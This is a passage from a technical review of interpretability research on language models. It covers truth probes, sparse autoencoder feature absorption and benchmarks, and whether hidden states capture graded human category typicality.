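A probe's output can also change when the text around a statement changes. A mean-difference probe, which is a common kind, gets its weights from the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, here true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied such a probe to Llama-3-8B as it processed a false statement about a city. The probe's output was 0.39 at the period, which correctly indicated "false". More text followed, and the output was 0.95 at the final question mark, which indicated "true". Most probes of truth use only the last token, so their output depends on where the text ends.

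To reduce this dependence, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed a probe called sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement, on the assumption that only a few carry the signal. The training has three stages:

1. The researchers fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups. For a statement outside the target class, they require every token to fall on the negative side. For a statement in the class, they place a requirement only on the average. If one of n tokens is positive (+1) and the rest are negative (−1), the average is (2 − n)/n, or −0.8 for ten tokens.
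2. They use this classifier to score each token of the statements in the class. A token keeps a positive label only if its score is high and it belongs to the part that settles whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. They fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabeled tokens.

They do this separately for "true", "false" and "neither", and then convert the three scores into probabilities.

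The researchers also let the probe abstain, using a method called conformal prediction. They set aside some labeled statements and measure how well each fits its own label. They then discard a label for a new statement if the statement fits it worse than about 90 percent of the set-aside statements fit their own labels. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that label; otherwise it abstains. On average, the correct label will be among those that remain at least 90 percent of the time, provided that the new statements come from the same population as the set-aside ones, so a probe calibrated only on statements about shirts and cucumbers has no such guarantee for statements about bandaids.

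Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored the sAwMIL probe with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On Word Definitions, the probe averaged 0.87 when trained on other word definitions, 0.70 when trained on drugs and 0.63 when trained on cities. The models and test statements were the same each time, so a sizable part of the probe's boundary depended on the topic of its training examples.

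Averaged over the models and datasets, the three-way probes still scored much higher than prompting, although some ordinary two-way probes scored lower than prompting in some settings. When prompted, the models tended to overuse one label. For example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B chose "false" too often. This resembles a threshold offset, which a probe can correct during training. The probe for Word Definitions also had 4,717 labeled training statements, while the prompts included no examples, so its advantage reflects both the information in the hidden states and the help from the labels. Both methods were scored against factual labels, so the scores do not measure how often the probe and the answers agreed with each other.

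The "neither" class is a poor substitute for a "borderline" class because its statements are about invented things. No one can say whether the city of Staakess is in Marbate, because neither place exists. With a bookend, people know all the relevant facts and are still unsure whether to call it furniture. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that their invented statements may not represent ambiguous ones. A "borderline" class would need training examples on which competent people disagree.

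### Relabeling the training examples

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a boundary moves when the definition of "true" changes, using the same sixteen models and three subjects and the sAwMIL method. The researchers added a set of fictional statements to the true, false and invented ones, such as "Snozzberry is a type of berry", which comes from Roald Dahl's books. A model's training data probably includes snozzberries but not the invented words, which the researchers call synthetic.

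They first trained a probe to separate true statements from false, synthetic and fictional ones, and from random vectors generated to resemble hidden states. They then moved the synthetic statements to the "true" side, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true test statements it no longer classified as true. They called these changes retractions, and changes in the opposite direction expansions. They repeated the procedure with the fictional statements.

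To test the models' answers, the researchers put 100 synthetic or fictional statements at the start of the prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They compared the answer with the one the model gave when nothing preceded the question.

Dies and colleagues reported retractions as a share of all true test statements. The probe's highest rate was 32.7 percent, for word definitions after synthetic relabeling. With expansions included, that relabeling changed 41 percent of the probe's classifications of true definitions, compared with 9 percent for fictional relabeling. Only a statement initially counted as true can be retracted, and the models initially called 40 percent of the true definitions true, while the probe classified 70 percent as true. The table therefore recalculates retractions as a share of the statements each method initially counted as true.

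| Subject | Probe, synthetic | Probe, fictional | Answers, synthetic | Answers, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.3% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Drugs | 5.8% | 0.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Word definitions | 47% | 5.9% | 53% | 45% |

In every row, synthetic statements caused more retractions than fictional ones. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. On their account, unfamiliar material disrupts a model's judgments of truth the most. In most of the models' hidden states, synthetic statements lay fairly close to factual ones, while fictional statements formed a more separate group.

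### Is the model unstable, or the probe?

This interpretation is doubtful for the probe because relabeling changed only the probe's weights, not the models or their hidden states. A retraction shows that a flat boundary fitted to the new labels leaves a true statement on the other side, which can happen even if the model firmly distinguishes true from false.

Suppose each statement's hidden state is a single number, with true statements at 1, false ones at −1 and synthetic ones at −3. A cutoff at 0 separates true statements from the rest, but no cutoff can put true and synthetic statements on one side and false ones on the other. If the synthetic statements outnumber the true ones, the cutoff with the fewest errors will group the true statements with the false ones. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, which gives a probe more ways to separate the groups, but the probe may face the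 same trade-off wherever the groups overlap.

Group sizes may have contributed to the 47 percent. Word Definitions had 3,500 synthetic statements and 2,469 true ones, while true statements outnumbered synthetic ones in the other two subjects. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Word Definitions had almost as many fictional statements as true ones, and relabeling the fictional ones caused few retractions.

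The random vectors are a useful check because they have no meaning that could be familiar or unfamiliar. For cities, labeling them "true" led to retractions of 2.0 percent, nearly the same as the 2.3 percent for synthetic statements. In a 2026 revision of their study, Dies and colleagues also ran the experiment with a mean-difference probe, and labeling the random vectors "true" then caused retractions of 40 percent for cities and 54 percent for drugs. They concluded that this instability came from the probe, not the models. The same reasoning applies to sAwMIL, which is less sensitive but also draws a new boundary through unchanged hidden states.

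In the original study of sixteen models, synthetic relabeling caused 3,233 retractions of true definitions by the sAwMIL probe. The revision covers those sixteen models and five more, with about 600 true definitions for each. Relabeling caused only 522 retractions across all 21 models, or 5.1 percent of the true definitions initially classified as true. The original sixteen models had not become more stable, so the drop must come from changes in the data, the choice of layers or the way the researchers trained the probe.

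The pattern also weakened. For word definitions, the revised study's probe made 522 retractions after synthetic relabeling, 528 after fictional relabeling and 495 after the random vectors were labeled "true". For cities, fictional statements caused more retractions than the original synthetic statements (271 versus 97). The probe results therefore give little support to the idea that familiarity determines how securely a model represents the truth.

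The changes in the models' answers are different, because adding 100 statements to a prompt changes the hidden states that follow. The retractions are real changes in behavior, but the original baseline had no preceding text, so any long list might have caused some of them. Even fictional statements, supposedly the less disruptive kind, led the models to retract 43 to 60 percent of the truths they had initially affirmed. In the revision, Dies and colleagues tried a baseline that began the prompt with true statements, and the conditions ranked in largely the same order. That supports a difference between synthetic and fictional statements, but it does not show how much of the total effect comes from either.

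The direction of the changes also varied by subject. For cities, synthetic statements led to 3,629 retractions and only 567 expansions, as a shift in the cutoff would produce. For word definitions, they led to 2,115 retractions and 1,647 expansions, and a model's original answer only weakly predicted its later one. Models called a true definition true 47 percent of the time if they had initially called it true, and 28 percent of the time if they had initially called it false or neither. However, these totals combine sixteen models, and some of the movement in both directions could come from models whose cutoffs shifted in opposite directions.

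The table doesn't show whether probes are steadier than answers, because the researchers changed the labels for the probes but the input for the answers. A fairer test would fit a probe once, add the same 100 statements to the prompt, and apply the unchanged probe to the new hidden states. If the probe's classifications changed along with the answers, the added text would have altered the information the probe uses. If only the answers changed, the cause would more likely be how the model turns that information into a reply.

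In the revised study, researchers also grouped the retracted statements by their hidden states and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, describe what each group had in common. Some groups contained doubtful category members. Five models had a group with broad or unusual categories, such as a violin as a "string" or canola as an oil, and four had a group with competing classifications, such as the star Rigel as a binary or a double star. But 19 models had groups of rare or archaic words, and 18 had groups of technical terms. The researchers had also named ambiguity, rarity and technicality as patterns for Claude to consider, so it is not surprising that Claude mentioned them. These results suggest that borderline claims are less stable, but a proper test would compare the retraction rates of borderline and clear claims that use equally common words.

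### Choosing what the category excludes

The retraining results illustrate that a probe's boundary depends on what the researcher puts outside the category as well as inside it. This complicates a finding by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who report that the directions for "true" and "false" in the hidden states are not exact opposites and take this as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their "true" probe separates true statements from both false and "neither" statements, while their "false" probe separates false statements from both true and "neither" statements. Because the probes solve different problems, their directions could fail to be exact opposites even if true and false statements lay at opposite ends of a single line.

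In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe delineation, a method for controlling what a probe's two groups of texts have in common. They tested it on four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept and collected 30,000 short passages adapted from Project Gutenberg. For each passage, they had GPT-4o write two new texts with the same sentence structure, one expressing the concept and one without it. In a pair for ambition, one speaker says, "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and the other says, "I need the followers to see this". A probe cannot easily tell these texts apart by length, grammar or subject.

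GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions, so the researchers relabeled every text with a separately prompted classifier. They revised the classifier's prompt until it matched human labels on more than 90 percent of at least 360 examples, and they kept only pairs in which the two texts received opposite labels. This left 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept. Linear probes trained on these examples detected all four concepts in Llama-3-8B well above chance at every layer after the initial word vectors. As further checks, they scrambled the labels or the input tokens, and they compressed the hidden states so that a probe had fewer weights for memorizing examples. Probes with fewer than 80 weights still achieved good accuracy.

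The method makes it less likely that a probe has learned an irrelevant feature of the text, but it contrasts a concept with its absence rather than with closely related concepts. A text without ambition may also lack determination, hope or greed, so a probe could score well by detecting any kind of striving. The filtering also tends to remove borderline cases, because a pair whose texts both seem somewhat ambitious is likely to receive the same label twice. And because GPT-4o applied the definition, the probe learns GPT-4o's boundary, which may differ from that of the model under study.

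For clothing, a researcher could train two probes on matched sentences, using different non-members for each. One probe might learn to separate "She put the shirt in the drawer" from "She put the spoon in the drawer". The other might use blankets, towels and handbags instead of spoons, since these, like clothes, are made of fabric or used on the body. Both probes should classify a new shirt correctly. If they disagree about whether a bandaid is clothing, its classification depends on which non-members the researcher chose, and comparing either probe with the model's own answer would partly measure that choice.

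## Where sparse features fall silent inside a category

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, is trained without a list of members and non-members. Category membership therefore plays no part in where training puts a feature's boundary, and a feature labeled "clothing" can be inactive on obvious examples of clothing. Such a feature is not necessarily a better guide than a probe to the model's own category.

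### How training sets a feature's threshold

In a basic sparse autoencoder, a feature is active on a hidden state h if e·h + a is above zero, where e is the feature's row of encoder weights and a is a constant. A linear probe uses the same rule, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, view a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. But a probe's weights come from labeled examples, while e and a come from training to reconstruct hidden states with little feature activity. If the feature is inactive on "scarf" but other features supply what it would have contributed, the reconstruction is just as good.

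Two common designs, JumpReLU and Top-K autoencoders, change the rule for when a feature is active. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature has its own learned threshold, and any score below it becomes zero. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the k highest-scoring features on a token stay active, so whether a feature is active depends partly on the scores of other features. A clothing feature could have the same score on two words but be active on only one, because more features outscored it on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

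Individual features may not behave as their labels suggest, even when reconstruction is accurate. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that the overall score can be 0.99 even if 5 percent of features behave incorrectly, as long as the rest compensate.

### A feature for S that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied words grouped by first letter, so the categories had no borderline cases. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the new words and ran the same hidden states through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models.

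One autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines precision p, the share of a feature's active items that are members, with recall r, the share of members on which it is active:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

A feature active on seven of ten members and nothing else would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82.

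The S feature was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a feature that responds to variants of the word, such as "SHORT", was active. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S feature's cosine. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the S feature would have.

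To test whether this mattered to the model's answer, Chanin and colleagues set individual features to zero and measured the change in the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from that feature's vector and repeated the test, the feature no longer had a significant effect, so the answer had depended on the part of the vector that pointed toward S. This is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the general feature's role for one member of the category.

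### Why training rewards the gap

Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. In the simplest case, the hidden state is s + t for "short" and s for any other S word. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of solutions in which δ, the degree of absorption, runs from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder vector |
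|---|---|---|
| Begins with S | s − δt | s |
| "Short" | t | t + δs |

On another S word, the S feature has an activation of 1 and the "short" feature 0, so the output is s, as it should be. On "short", the S feature's activation is (s − δt)·(s + t) = 1 − δ, and the "short" feature's is 1. The output is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total activation on "short" is 2 − δ. This total falls from 2 without absorption, when both features are active, to 1 with full absorption, when only the "short" feature is active. Since training penalizes activity, it favors full absorption.

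Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data built from four such directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. When one direction, present in 5 percent of inputs, occurred only together with another, present in 25 percent, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. At these frequencies, the formula gives an average combined activation for the two features of 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it, a reduction of one sixth with no loss of accuracy.

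Absorption was only partial in less regular data. When the strength of the general direction varied, the general feature was still active alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific direction occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general feature's activation fell only to 0.67. Absorption can therefore begin even when the specific direction does not always imply the general one.

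The saving equals δ times the frequency of the specific direction, which also suggests that absorption is most likely for common members that have features of their own. A clothing feature may be more likely to miss "shirt" than "jerkin". People, by contrast, disagree most about items such as bandaids and bookends, so a clothing feature may be inactive on "bandaid" for reasons unrelated to doubt about whether a bandaid is clothing. The letter experiments cannot show how absorption relates to typicality, because words that begin with S are all equally good members of their category.

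### Measuring absorption

To count cases across many autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues used a three-step procedure for each letter:

1. They found the letter's main features. They started with the best single feature and added another whenever it raised the F1 of a small probe by more than 0.03.
2. They collected the tokens on which all the main features were inactive but a linear probe on the hidden states was correct.
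3. They estimated how much each other feature contributed to the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted an absorption if the most important feature had an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next and its cosine with the probe's direction was above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of members that the linear probe identified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer active per token.

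None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the linear probes' F1. Those with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with many tended to have the opposite. The boundary of a letter feature therefore depends partly on how sparse a researcher makes the autoencoder, even though the language model stays the same.

The count is conservative because it excludes cases in which the main feature is weakly active or several features together encode the letter. The method doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the token where it will answer, so removing features at the original word has little effect.

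Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the count with a proportion. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the main features' contribution along the probe's direction and A the contribution of all other features that point the same way. If M falls short of the hidden state's own value in that direction, the token's score is

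absorption = A / (A + M)

Otherwise it is 0. The benchmark averages these scores and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

Suppose a letter has ten members, and its main feature is active on seven. Those seven each score 0 if the main feature supplies the whole letter direction, and the remaining three each score 1 if other features supply all of it. The average is then 0.3, and the benchmark reports 0.7.

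That figure can differ from the share of members on which the feature is active. If the feature supplied only 80 percent of the direction on each of the seven members where it is active, the average would be (7 × 0.2 + 3 × 1)/10 = 0.44, and the score would be 0.56. A feature that was active on all ten members but supplied 70 percent of the direction on each would also score 0.7. A researcher who wants to know where a feature's boundary lies should therefore report recall as well. The published settings also count even a tiny positive contribution from another feature, so some of the measured absorption may be incidental overlap.

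In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six other SAEBench measures and found that scores on two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained, which suggests that they measure something other than quality. Chanin excluded the absorption score because it diagnoses a specific failure and is not a general measure of quality.

### Splitting, nested designs and overlapping features

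Feature splitting also leaves a category without a single complete feature, but it is easier to repair. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L". Neither covers the whole category, but a researcher can count a token as a member if either is active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. In the paper's example of absorption, a feature for numerical quantities remains but stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own features. The examples that activate it most strongly would still suggest the label "numbers", without showing that dates and percentages are missing.

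Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent such gaps. Their features are arranged in ordered groups, and they are trained to reconstruct the input accurately from the first group alone, from the first two groups, and so on. For example, "begins with S" might be in the first group and "short" in a later one. If the S feature were inactive on the word "short", the first group's reconstruction would lack the S direction, and the loss would rise. The general feature therefore has to stay active on specific members. This protection should not extend to two features in the same group, since they always appear in the same reconstructions.

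Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores at the usual levels of activity, though they reconstructed hidden states somewhat less accurately than the leading designs. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in the other designs but only slightly worse in Matryoshka autoencoders. Martin-Linares and Ling report that features in these autoencoders can still be redundant and can differ between training runs.

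The nested design assumes that the specific feature belongs inside the general one, as "short" belongs among the S words. Zhang and colleagues question this assumption by comparing the set of items in a category with the set of items on which a feature is active. They examined 36 SAEBench autoencoders on 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they chose the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens. Only 5 percent of these features closely matched their letter, and most were too broad. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" somewhere near the start. A different selection rule might have found closer matches.

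In one Top-K autoencoder, the S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with S. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead, but that feature was also active on "estanding", which does not begin with S. Among the features that absorbed part of a letter, 99.99 percent were not nested inside the letter's main feature, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter. Absorption can therefore occur between two features that only overlap. Most absorbing features responded to particular words or word stems, and each accounted for only about 1 percent of the main feature's misses. Adding two or three features would therefore not fill the gaps, although it does after a split.

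Zhang and colleagues also found that, in Top-K autoencoders, the main feature usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed but was excluded because other features scored higher. A researcher could detect many of these cases by reading the scores before the top k are selected. Allowing more features to be active also reduces these misses. As the limit rose, the probability that the general feature was active when the specific one was active increased from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99, but by then the features had begun to respond to unrelated things.

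Categories of meaning gave similarly mixed results. When a narrow feature lay mostly inside a broader but still fairly specific one, the pair matched a real hierarchy 70 percent of the time, as with Reuters and CNN under news media. But the features for days of the week often fell outside the feature for "time".

Even without absorption, a single feature may be unable to represent a category. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature of the basic kind can match a category exactly only if one flat boundary separates its members from everything else. On artificial two-dimensional data, the best single feature for a category surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405. Requiring seven features to be active at once raised the F1 to 0.887.

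### Sparse features compared with trained probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the hidden state at the last token. For the sparse probes, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier fitted directly to the hidden states.

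For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its AUC on new items. Adding sparse probes to the options led them to choose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average AUC. Sparse probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2 percent of the tasks. They also brought no overall improvement when training examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the classes or partly mislabeled.

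A single sparse feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Its automatic label referred to mentions of living rooms, but it mainly detected the English words.

Chanin measured how accurately classifiers perform with only a few features, using an expanded test based on the same 113 datasets. With an autoencoder of about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using one feature averaged 76.3 percent accuracy, and those that could use five averaged 80.0 percent.

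*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) separated the quality of the features from the quality of their labels. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote passages that contained each concept, and difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The supervised methods had 144 labeled examples per concept. The average AUCs were as follows.

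| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' average hidden states | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Separate language model asked to rate the passage | 0.929 |
| Sparse feature chosen with the labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 |

The concepts came from the sparse features' automatic labels, which should have given the features with those labels an advantage. Yet choosing features using labeled examples instead of the automatic labels raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the gap between sparse features and probes on this test therefore came from choosing the wrong feature, which Wu and colleagues partly blame on the automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels and selection also made sparse features more effective at steering a model's text. The high score for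 word counts suggests that many passages were easy to classify from vocabulary alone, so the test provides little evidence about borderline members.

Relying on labeled examples to choose the feature also removes part of the reason for using an autoencoder. The labels determine which of thousands of boundaries the researcher calls the model's category, even though they don't change the feature's weights.

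A sparse feature also cannot rank borderline items that fall below its threshold, because its activation is exactly zero on all of them. Suppose a feature is active on seven of ten members and on no non-members. The three inactive members tie with every non-member, and if each tie counts as half a win, the AUC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A researcher can rank the inactive items by the score e·h + a, before negative values become zero. But absorption lowers that score too, because the general feature's encoder weights include −δt. A low score for "bandaid" could therefore reflect a separate bandaid feature and not the model's doubt about whether a bandaid is clothing.

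### How often a feature misses similar text

A feature's label is based on texts that activate it, so those texts can show that the feature responds to harmful requests, for example, but not how many harmful requests it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which the feature was active and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

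One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about a million features, and most of those tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with clear automatic interpretations, 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

Flaws in the new texts rarely explained the misses. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for real texts on which the feature was active. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider, as expected from absorption, although Tian and colleagues did not establish how much of the decline it caused.

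These figures may understate the problem for categories. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which may have favored simpler features. The new texts also imitate examples that already activate the feature. If a clothing feature is active mainly on shirts and coats, the imitations will probably describe more shirts and coats. High sensitivity would then show that the feature responds reliably to familiar garments, but it would not show whether the feature also responds to scarves or bandaids.

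### What the model answers when its feature is inactive

The model ordinarily answers without the autoencoder, so an inactive feature cannot make it answer "no". The S feature was inactive on "short", yet the model could give the right letter. The experiment with the "short" feature showed that the autoencoder had put the information supporting the answer in that feature.

In that case, the sparse feature clearly failed to track what the model knew, but the absorption rate does not measure how often features and answers disagree. To count an absorption, Chanin and colleagues required the linear probe to classify the word correctly and the model's preference for the right letter to fall when the absorbing feature was removed. They did not require the model to answer correctly, and its preference for the right letter can fall even if its first choice was already wrong.

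The classifier comparisons don't fill this gap because their verbal judgments come from other models. In *AxBench*, a separate language model rated the passages. Kantamneni and colleagues come closer to addressing borderline cases. Using a standard collection of English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, they found a sparse feature that was active on ungrammatical text and often contradicted the labels. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label on 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

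The probe may have learned the labelers' mistakes, while the feature's weights were trained without labels, which is an advantage where the labels are doubtful. But the result compares Gemma's hidden states with answers from three other models, so it doesn't show what Gemma itself would have answered. Some of the disputed sentences may also be borderline rather than mislabeled.

A direct test would compare the model's answers about category members that activate its category feature with its answers about members that don't but that a linear probe still classifies correctly. The words in the two sets should be equally common, since a model may answer less accurately about rare words. If the model answered equally well on both sets, the feature's gaps would be due to the autoencoder. If it did worse on the members that don't activate the feature, the feature's boundary would provide some information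 about the boundary in the model's answers.

No correct answer is available for a bandaid, so the researcher would have to use the answer margin. If the clothing feature is inactive but the model narrowly answers "yes", the researcher could look for another active feature whose decoder vector points partly toward clothing, remove only that part, and measure the margin again. If the margin fell below zero, absorption would be a good explanation for the inactive feature. If the margin did not change, the "yes" would probably depend on information outside the clothing direction, or on clothing information that the model had already moved to a later token.

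## Do hidden states carry the graded categories that people report?

People rate a robin as a better bird than a penguin, and they split their votes on whether items like bandaids and bookends belong to a category. A probe can separate shirts from cucumbers even if the hidden states contain nothing about such degrees of membership. Researchers have looked for these gradations in language models mostly by correlating a quantity from the model with human ratings or votes.

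In the earliest of these studies, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used output probabilities rather than hidden states. They gave models prompts such as "A robin is a" and measured the log probability of the category name, in this case "bird". For 565 items from Rosch's 1975 ratings, they computed Spearman's correlation (ρ) between these log probabilities and people's typicality ratings. Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rank orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 across the models.

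A second test measured the probability that models assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The verb is made up, so models can't rely on known facts. People generalize more readily from typical members of a category than from atypical ones. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to repeat phrases, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.45.

Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality, but the models they tested, such as BERT and GPT-2, were far weaker than current ones. The study also measured next-word probabilities rather than verbal judgments. On the first test, a simple program that tracks sequences of up to five words did almost as well as several of the smaller neural networks, so part of the match may come from how often words occur together.

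### Clusters and typicality

For each of their 1,049 items, Shani and colleagues took the static embedding, the fixed vector a model assigns to a token before any layer has processed it. They also took the hidden state at each layer when the word appeared in a neutral sentence such as "This is a bandaid."

They first tested whether the vectors fall into the same groups as the human categories. An algorithm called k-means sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were categories, keeping each vector close to the average of its cluster. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measured how well the clusters matched the categories:

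AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about its category. E is the expected value of I if the items were shuffled among the clusters at random, and H is the value of I if the clusters and categories were identical. A perfect match scores 1, and random clustering scores about 0.

An AMI score can be much lower than the percentage of items clustered correctly. Suppose 100 birds and 100 fruits are split into two clusters, one with 75 birds and 25 fruits and the other with 25 birds and 75 fruits. Knowing an item's cluster then gives only 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether it is a bird or a fruit, and the AMI is also about 0.19. For an AMI of 0.55, each cluster would have to be about 91 percent correct.

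Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. These figures may be too high. The researchers picked the best layer using the same human categories they scored it on. Their appendix also gives much lower scores for static embeddings on the individual datasets, from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama-3-8B. Scores this low cannot average 0.45, so the headline figure was presumably calculated differently.

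The AMI scores show that vectors for birds tend to lie apart from vectors for furniture. Shani and colleagues also take them as evidence that models capture the boundaries of human categories, but they are little evidence of where either category ends. K-means puts every item in some cluster, so it cannot leave an item outside all the categories. An item's human category is the list on which it appeared, and one of Rosch's lists of birds included the bat, so a model scores lower for separating bats from birds.

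The second test concerned typicality. For each item, such as "robin", the researchers computed the cosine between its vector and the vector for its category's name, "bird". They then correlated these cosines with human typicality ratings. The table gives the correlation (ρ) for four of the models on each set of norms.

| Model and vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
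|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-70B, best clustering layer | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B, static | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, best clustering layer | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best clustering layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Most of the large models scored below 0.2. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, did better than any of them.

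Shani and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which the layers that best separate categories preserve typicality worse than static embeddings do. The three models in the table fit this pattern, but the full results are less consistent. On Rosch's 1975 ratings, the largest set, 30 models have scores for both static embeddings and the best clustering layer. The correlation with human ratings was lower at the clustering layer in 15 of them, higher in 13 and the same in two.

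Their broader conclusion is that language models compress concepts, while human categories keep "inefficient" detail. They base it on a score for any way of sorting items into groups:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's identity shares with its group, and spread is the average squared distance of the vectors from the center of their group. The researchers set β to 1 and found that k-means clusters always had a lower, and so more efficient, L than the human categories. That result is close to guaranteed, because k-means reduces spread among the model's own vectors, whereas the human categories came from psychologists who had never seen those vectors. Complexity is also greatest when the groups are equal in size, and Rosch's ten lists, with 50 to 60 items each, come close to the maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The human categories are therefore at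 a disadvantage on both terms, whatever people's concepts are like.

### Is cosine too weak a measure?

A low correlation between cosines and typicality ratings could mean that the vectors contain little information about typicality, or that cosine is a poor way to detect it. Cosine compares whole vectors, and the hidden state for "robin" also reflects grammar, word frequency and everything else that helps predict the next word. These can outweigh a direction along which birds vary in typicality. A probe could pick out that direction if it has examples to learn from.

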